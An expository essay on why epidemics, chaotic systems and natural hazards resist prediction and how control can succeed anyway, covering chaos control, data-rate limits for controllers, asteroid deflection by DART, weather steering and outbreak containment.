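Chance matters most when an outbreak is small. Let R be the average number of people whom each patient infects. If R is 0.8, an outbreak that starts with one case will have five cases on average in the simplest random model, with a standard deviation of 13. More than half the time, the first patient infects nobody. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* shows that the standard deviation exceeds the average when R is above about 0.41, even for a forecaster who knows every rate exactly. In the same model, an outbreak that starts with one case and has an R of 2 has a 50% chance of dying out by chance before it becomes an epidemic.

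Once there are thousands of cases, chance differences between individual cases average out and the growth rate matters more. If cases double every five days, they grow 4,096-fold in 60 days. If they double every six days, they grow 1,024-fold, so a one-day error in the doubling time produces a fourfold error in the forecast. A tenfold better estimate of the growth rate makes the forecast horizon ten times longer, as long as the rate itself doesn't change, whereas in a chaotic system a tenfold better measurement only adds a fixed amount of time.

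Rates change because people change their behaviour. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, modelled the first COVID-19 wave in Spain with one group who could catch the virus and another confined at home. People moved into confinement at rate q and left at rate p, for essential work or because they broke the rules. In the long run, confinement multiplies R by p/(p + q), and the epidemic shrinks only if the product is below 1. If R is 3 and people enter confinement four times as fast as they leave, R falls to 0.6. If they enter only as fast as they leave, R falls to 1.5, and cases keep growing, but more slowly.

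The two situations look alike at first because the curve bends in both. With data up to 29 March, the model fitted the past well but gave only a 26% chance that the epidemic would peak under the existing measures. Spain tightened its lockdown the next day, and the peak came around 18 April. Using data from after the peak, Castro and colleagues forecast that active cases would fall below 1,000 sometime in a three-month period around the end of October, but a second wave began that summer.

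They found similar uncertainty with artificial, error-free data, and concluded that the limit doesn't come from poor data. That claim is too strong in principle. A few days of perfect data would determine the rates of an exactly correct model, but the fitting method still allowed for noise. The conclusion holds in practice, because real counts are never perfect and a model fitted to March's data could not include decisions made in April.

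Scarpino and Petri (2019), in *On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks*, reached a more hopeful result without assuming any model. They examined weekly US records of nine diseases and counted how often each pattern of rises and falls occurred. Case counts from three successive weeks can rank in any of six orders. The series is more predictable if a few of these orders dominate, whereas past counts don't help with prediction if all six are equally common. Most single outbreaks were predictable by this measure, but longer records were less so, which suggests that the process generating the cases changes over time. After measles vaccination began, for instance, the pattern of cases changed and became harder to predict.

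This doesn't contradict Castro and colleagues. The measure depends only on the order of the numbers, so an outbreak that grows by 1% a week looks the same as one that doubles. A new disease also has no long record. In Brazil's Zika epidemic, according to *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, estimates of the final size did not settle until shortly after the turning point.

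Better testing would help with part of this. *Predictability limit of partially observed systems* finds that the same kinds of disease records become less predictable as the share of infections observed falls. But testing can't show what a government will do next month, and the forecast itself may influence that decision. On 16 March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London estimated that 510,000 people in Great Britain would die if nothing was done to slow the virus. A week later the country was in lockdown. To forecast the actual number of deaths, the researchers would have had to predict the lockdown and their own report's effect on it.

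## Can control take the place of prediction?

People can often change an outcome they can't predict, as the lockdowns of 2020 changed the course of an epidemic that nobody could forecast exactly. Limits on prediction therefore need not limit people's ability to protect themselves. The mathematician John von Neumann hoped for this kind of control over the weather. His funding application for the first computer weather forecasts, which ran on the ENIAC in 1950, listed weather modification among the possible results, according to ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022). Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* explains that the physicist Freeman Dyson wrote the lines "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control" from his memory of a talk von Neumann gave at Princeton around 1950. People often credit the words to von Neumann himself.

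Dyson thought von Neumann was wrong. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* (Dubé and Després, 2000) quotes Dyson's 1985 view that a small disturbance to a chaotic motion leads only to another chaotic motion, never to a stable one. In 1990, three researchers at the University of Maryland showed that small pushes can stabilise many chaotic systems if somebody measures the system and times the pushes correctly.

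### How experts play pinball

Pinball shows the difference between predicting a system and controlling it. Nobody can predict the ball's path among the three disks for more than about 12 bounces, yet some people play far better than others. Heninger explains that professionals avoid the disks, where the motion is chaotic. They catch the ball on the flippers and aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to them. Each catch removes the errors that have built up, so they don't carry over to the next shot. Some ramps release extra balls after a few uses, and Heninger guesses that designers do this to bring the chaos back.

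Heninger concludes that chaos limits a player's ability, and it does if the player has to keep the ball among the disks. But the 12-bounce limit on prediction doesn't determine how many points an expert can score, because the expert's strategy never needs a forecast that long. A player who could ignore the rules might also put a magnet under the table and guide the ball directly.

Two other replies to the argument from chaos don't depend on control. First, the argument would rule out human success as well. If plans need predictions, and chaos is common and unpredictable, then people should achieve very little, but they build aircraft and eradicate diseases. Second, the argument assumes that people have already found nearly all the regularities a planner could use. Nobody has established this, and anyone who defends it also has to explain why human science should stop advancing.

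Both replies are sound, but the second doesn't show how many useful regularities are left. It also helps an attacker more than a guardian, because an attacker whose plan depends on an unpredictable system can choose another plan, while a guardian needs a way around the unpredictability of each hazard.

### One step of chaos control

A chaotic system typically has infinitely many periodic orbits, paths it would repeat forever if it were exactly on them. These orbits are unstable, so the system passes near one, drifts away and later passes near another. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) describes a method of waiting until the system comes close to a chosen orbit and then keeping it there with small pushes.

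The logistic map, a simple model of an animal population, shows how this works. If x is this year's population as a fraction of some maximum, next year's is r × x × (1 − x). When r is 3.8, the population jumps about chaotically. At x = 0.736842 it would stay the same every year, but any error grows 1.8 times a year and changes sign each time. Suppose a warden can change r by up to 0.1% by adjusting the animals' food:

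1. She waits until the population happens to come within 0.0001 of the target. A chaotic path eventually comes close to every point it can reach, but this typically takes thousands of steps.
2. One year she counts 0.736942, which is 0.0001 too high. If she did nothing, the next count would be about 0.00018 too low, and the one after that 0.00032 too high.
3. Raising r by some small amount raises the next count by about 0.194 times that amount. To cancel an error of 0.00018 she therefore raises r by 0.00018/0.194, or about 0.00093.
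4. The next count is within a ten-millionth of the target. She counts again and makes a much smaller correction.

Dubé and Després ran this method on a computer with the same limits. They held the map on five orbits in turn, for 2,000 steps each. In systems with more variables, errors usually grow in some directions and shrink in others, and the controller has to cancel only the ones that grow. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) reports that laboratories have used the method on a magnetic ribbon, an electrical circuit, a laser, a loop of heated fluid and an oscillating chemical reaction.

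Chaos is an advantage here because a chaotic system has many different orbits to choose from, whereas small pushes can hardly change a system that already repeats a stable cycle. But the method can only select an orbit that the system already has, so it can't prevent a disaster if every orbit includes one.

Weaker pushes also mean a longer wait before control begins. In the kind of system that Ott and colleagues analysed, halving the largest permitted push more than doubles the average wait. Noise can knock the system off its orbit, and then the wait starts again. Such lapses are tolerable in a laser, but not in a system where a single one would be catastrophic.

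Control still requires some prediction. Some systems change faster than anyone can measure them, calculate a correction and apply it. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) describes a way to handle this by calculating each correction one or more cycles in advance. The controller only has to forecast far enough ahead to cover its own delay.

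### How much information control needs

A controller must receive information at least as fast as the instability creates uncertainty. Suppose a device could nudge the pinball after every bounce. The error in the ball's position grows fivefold per bounce, so a range of possible positions 1 mm wide becomes 5 mm wide. To get back to 1 mm, the device needs information about which fifth of the new range the ball is in, which takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, per bounce. By the data-rate theorem, no controller can keep such a system stable with less on average, however intelligent it is.

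Fresh disturbances raise the requirement slightly if every message has to be the same length. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) proved that for fivefold growth, each message needs at least six possible values, and that six are enough. Suppose each bounce also knocks the ball off course by up to 0.1 mm. If the ball is within 0.6 mm of its intended path, a message with six possible values locates it to within 0.1 mm either way. The next bounce turns this into 0.5 mm and the new disturbance adds up to 0.1 mm, so the error never exceeds 0.6 mm. With five values, the possible error would grow by 0.1 mm at every bounce.

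This explains how control can succeed where prediction fails. To predict thirty bounces to within 2 cm, a forecaster would have to measure the start to within 2 × 10⁻²³ metres, far smaller than an atomic nucleus. That single measurement would have to supply about 70 bits of information. The device needs slightly more in total, but it gets them a few at a time, from measurements no finer than 0.2 mm.

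When errors grow in several independent directions, the minimum data rate for control is the sum of the base-2 logarithms of their growth factors, according to *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information* (2015), which builds on a theorem by Nair and Evans. A system with a thousand directions in which errors double at every step therefore needs at least 1,000 bits per step. A computer can easily process that much data, but somebody has to install sensors that measure the right thousand quantities in time.

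Touchette and Lloyd proved a more general bound in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. Each bit of information a controller gathers by observing a system lets it remove at most one bit more of uncertainty about that system than the best possible action would without observing it.

Suppose a valve at the chemical plant is equally likely to be open or closed, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the engineer's only lever switches the valve to its other position, pulling it without looking leaves the odds unchanged. If she looks first, she gains one bit and can make sure the valve is closed. But a spring that shuts the valve from either position removes the same uncertainty without any observation. Similarly, a pendulum will balance upside down without any measurement if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough. In the chaos control described above, every available push leaves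 the system chaotic if applied blindly, so the controller has to keep measuring.

A superintelligence could not get more from an observation than this bound allows, but it could choose better observations, and it might find blind actions, like the spring, that people have missed. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) extends the analysis to chaotic systems with many variables and applies it to reducing drag in a turbulent flow along a wall. Touchette and Lloyd caution that reducing uncertainty is necessary for control but not sufficient. A controller could be nearly certain of a system's state and still have no way to move it to a safe one.

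### When the push is too weak

The data-rate theorem allows the controller to push as hard as it likes. Real pushes have a maximum strength, u. If an error x grows by a factor a at each step and the controller then pushes it back by u, the new error is ax − u. This is smaller than x only if

x < u/(a − 1)

If the error grows fivefold with each bounce and the largest possible push is 1 cm, the controller must act while the error is below 2.5 mm. Above that, even the strongest push can't stop the error from growing. A push five times as strong would let the controller start only one bounce later, so a large increase in strength makes up for only a small delay in detection. Similarly, a large improvement in measurement extends a forecast only a little.

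Control needs early detection, a strong enough intervention, and time for it to work. Natural hazards differ greatly in how well they meet these conditions.

### Asteroids

On 26 September 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft deliberately hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across that orbits a larger one. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026) reports that the impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit of 11 hours and 55 minutes by 33 minutes, or nearly 5%.

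The corresponding change in speed was only about 2.7 millimetres per second. For an asteroid that orbits the Sun, such a change would also alter the length of its year, and after 25 years the asteroid would be about one Earth radius from where it would otherwise have been. A push like DART's could therefore save a city from an asteroid of this size if astronomers found it decades before impact, but not a month before. Control depends on prediction here, because nobody would know to send a spacecraft without a forecast covering those decades.

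Before a close pass by a planet, a much smaller push can be enough. Changing an asteroid's velocity by one millimetre per second would carry it across the full width of Apophis's 2036 keyhole in about a week. The same sensitivity makes a careless push dangerous, since the push could move an asteroid into a keyhole it would otherwise have missed.

Engineers also have to predict what a push will do. The European spacecraft Hera has now reached Dimorphos, and its team presented the first findings on 25 November 2026. Business Today's *NASA’s asteroid crash test left a crater* reports that the crater is almost as large as the asteroid, and that Dimorphos, which used to keep the same face towards its companion, now tumbles. Hera has yet to measure the asteroid's mass, which researchers need to work out how much momentum the collision transferred and what hitting a different asteroid would do.

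### Earthquakes and storms

Nobody knows how to stop an earthquake. Pumping water underground can set off small ones, but releasing the energy of one magnitude 8 earthquake would take about a million of magnitude 4, any of which might grow into a large one. In 2017, engineers injecting water for a geothermal project at Pohang, South Korea, triggered an earthquake of about magnitude 5.5. A superintelligence might find a safer way to prevent large earthquakes, but it would need more than a perfect forecast of the date, which would let people leave but wouldn't keep buildings from falling.

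The weather may offer more opportunities for control. Physics World's *weather could be controlled by making tiny changes to chaotic system* describes a proposal by Miyoshi and Sun to steer weather within its natural variability, for example by moving heavy rain to where it would do less damage. So far, as ThatsMaths notes, they have shown only that tiny pushes can keep a very simplified model in one of its two patterns of flow. The real atmosphere has far more variables, and nobody has built devices that could push it precisely in enough places. A push would still change the weather beyond the predictability horizon, but nobody could tell whether for better or worse. A controller would therefore have to keep measuring and pushing, aiming each push at most a week or two ahead.

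### Outbreaks

Health workers can stop an outbreak, but their capacity is limited. Suppose each patient infects two others, and workers can isolate 100 patients per round of infection before those patients infect anyone. If they start when there are 150 patients, the 50 left free infect 100 others, and the workers can isolate all of them in the next round. If they start at 250 patients, 150 remain free, and the next three rounds have 300, 400 and 600 patients. The outbreak grows out of control once it exceeds 200 patients, and doubling the workers' capacity would give them only one more round to notice it.

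The available time also depends on the disease. In 2003, isolation and quarantine stopped SARS after about 8,000 known cases, partly because patients were most infectious well after they fell ill. People with COVID-19 often infect others before they have symptoms, so isolating them when they fall ill may be too late.

Control can also work when the forecast remains uncertain. In December 1997, after H5N1 bird flu had infected 18 people in Hong Kong and killed six, the authorities slaughtered well over a million chickens in a few days, and the human cases stopped. Nobody could say how likely the virus had been to cause a pandemic, but the authorities knew where it was coming from and could remove the source while it was still confined to the territory's farms and markets.
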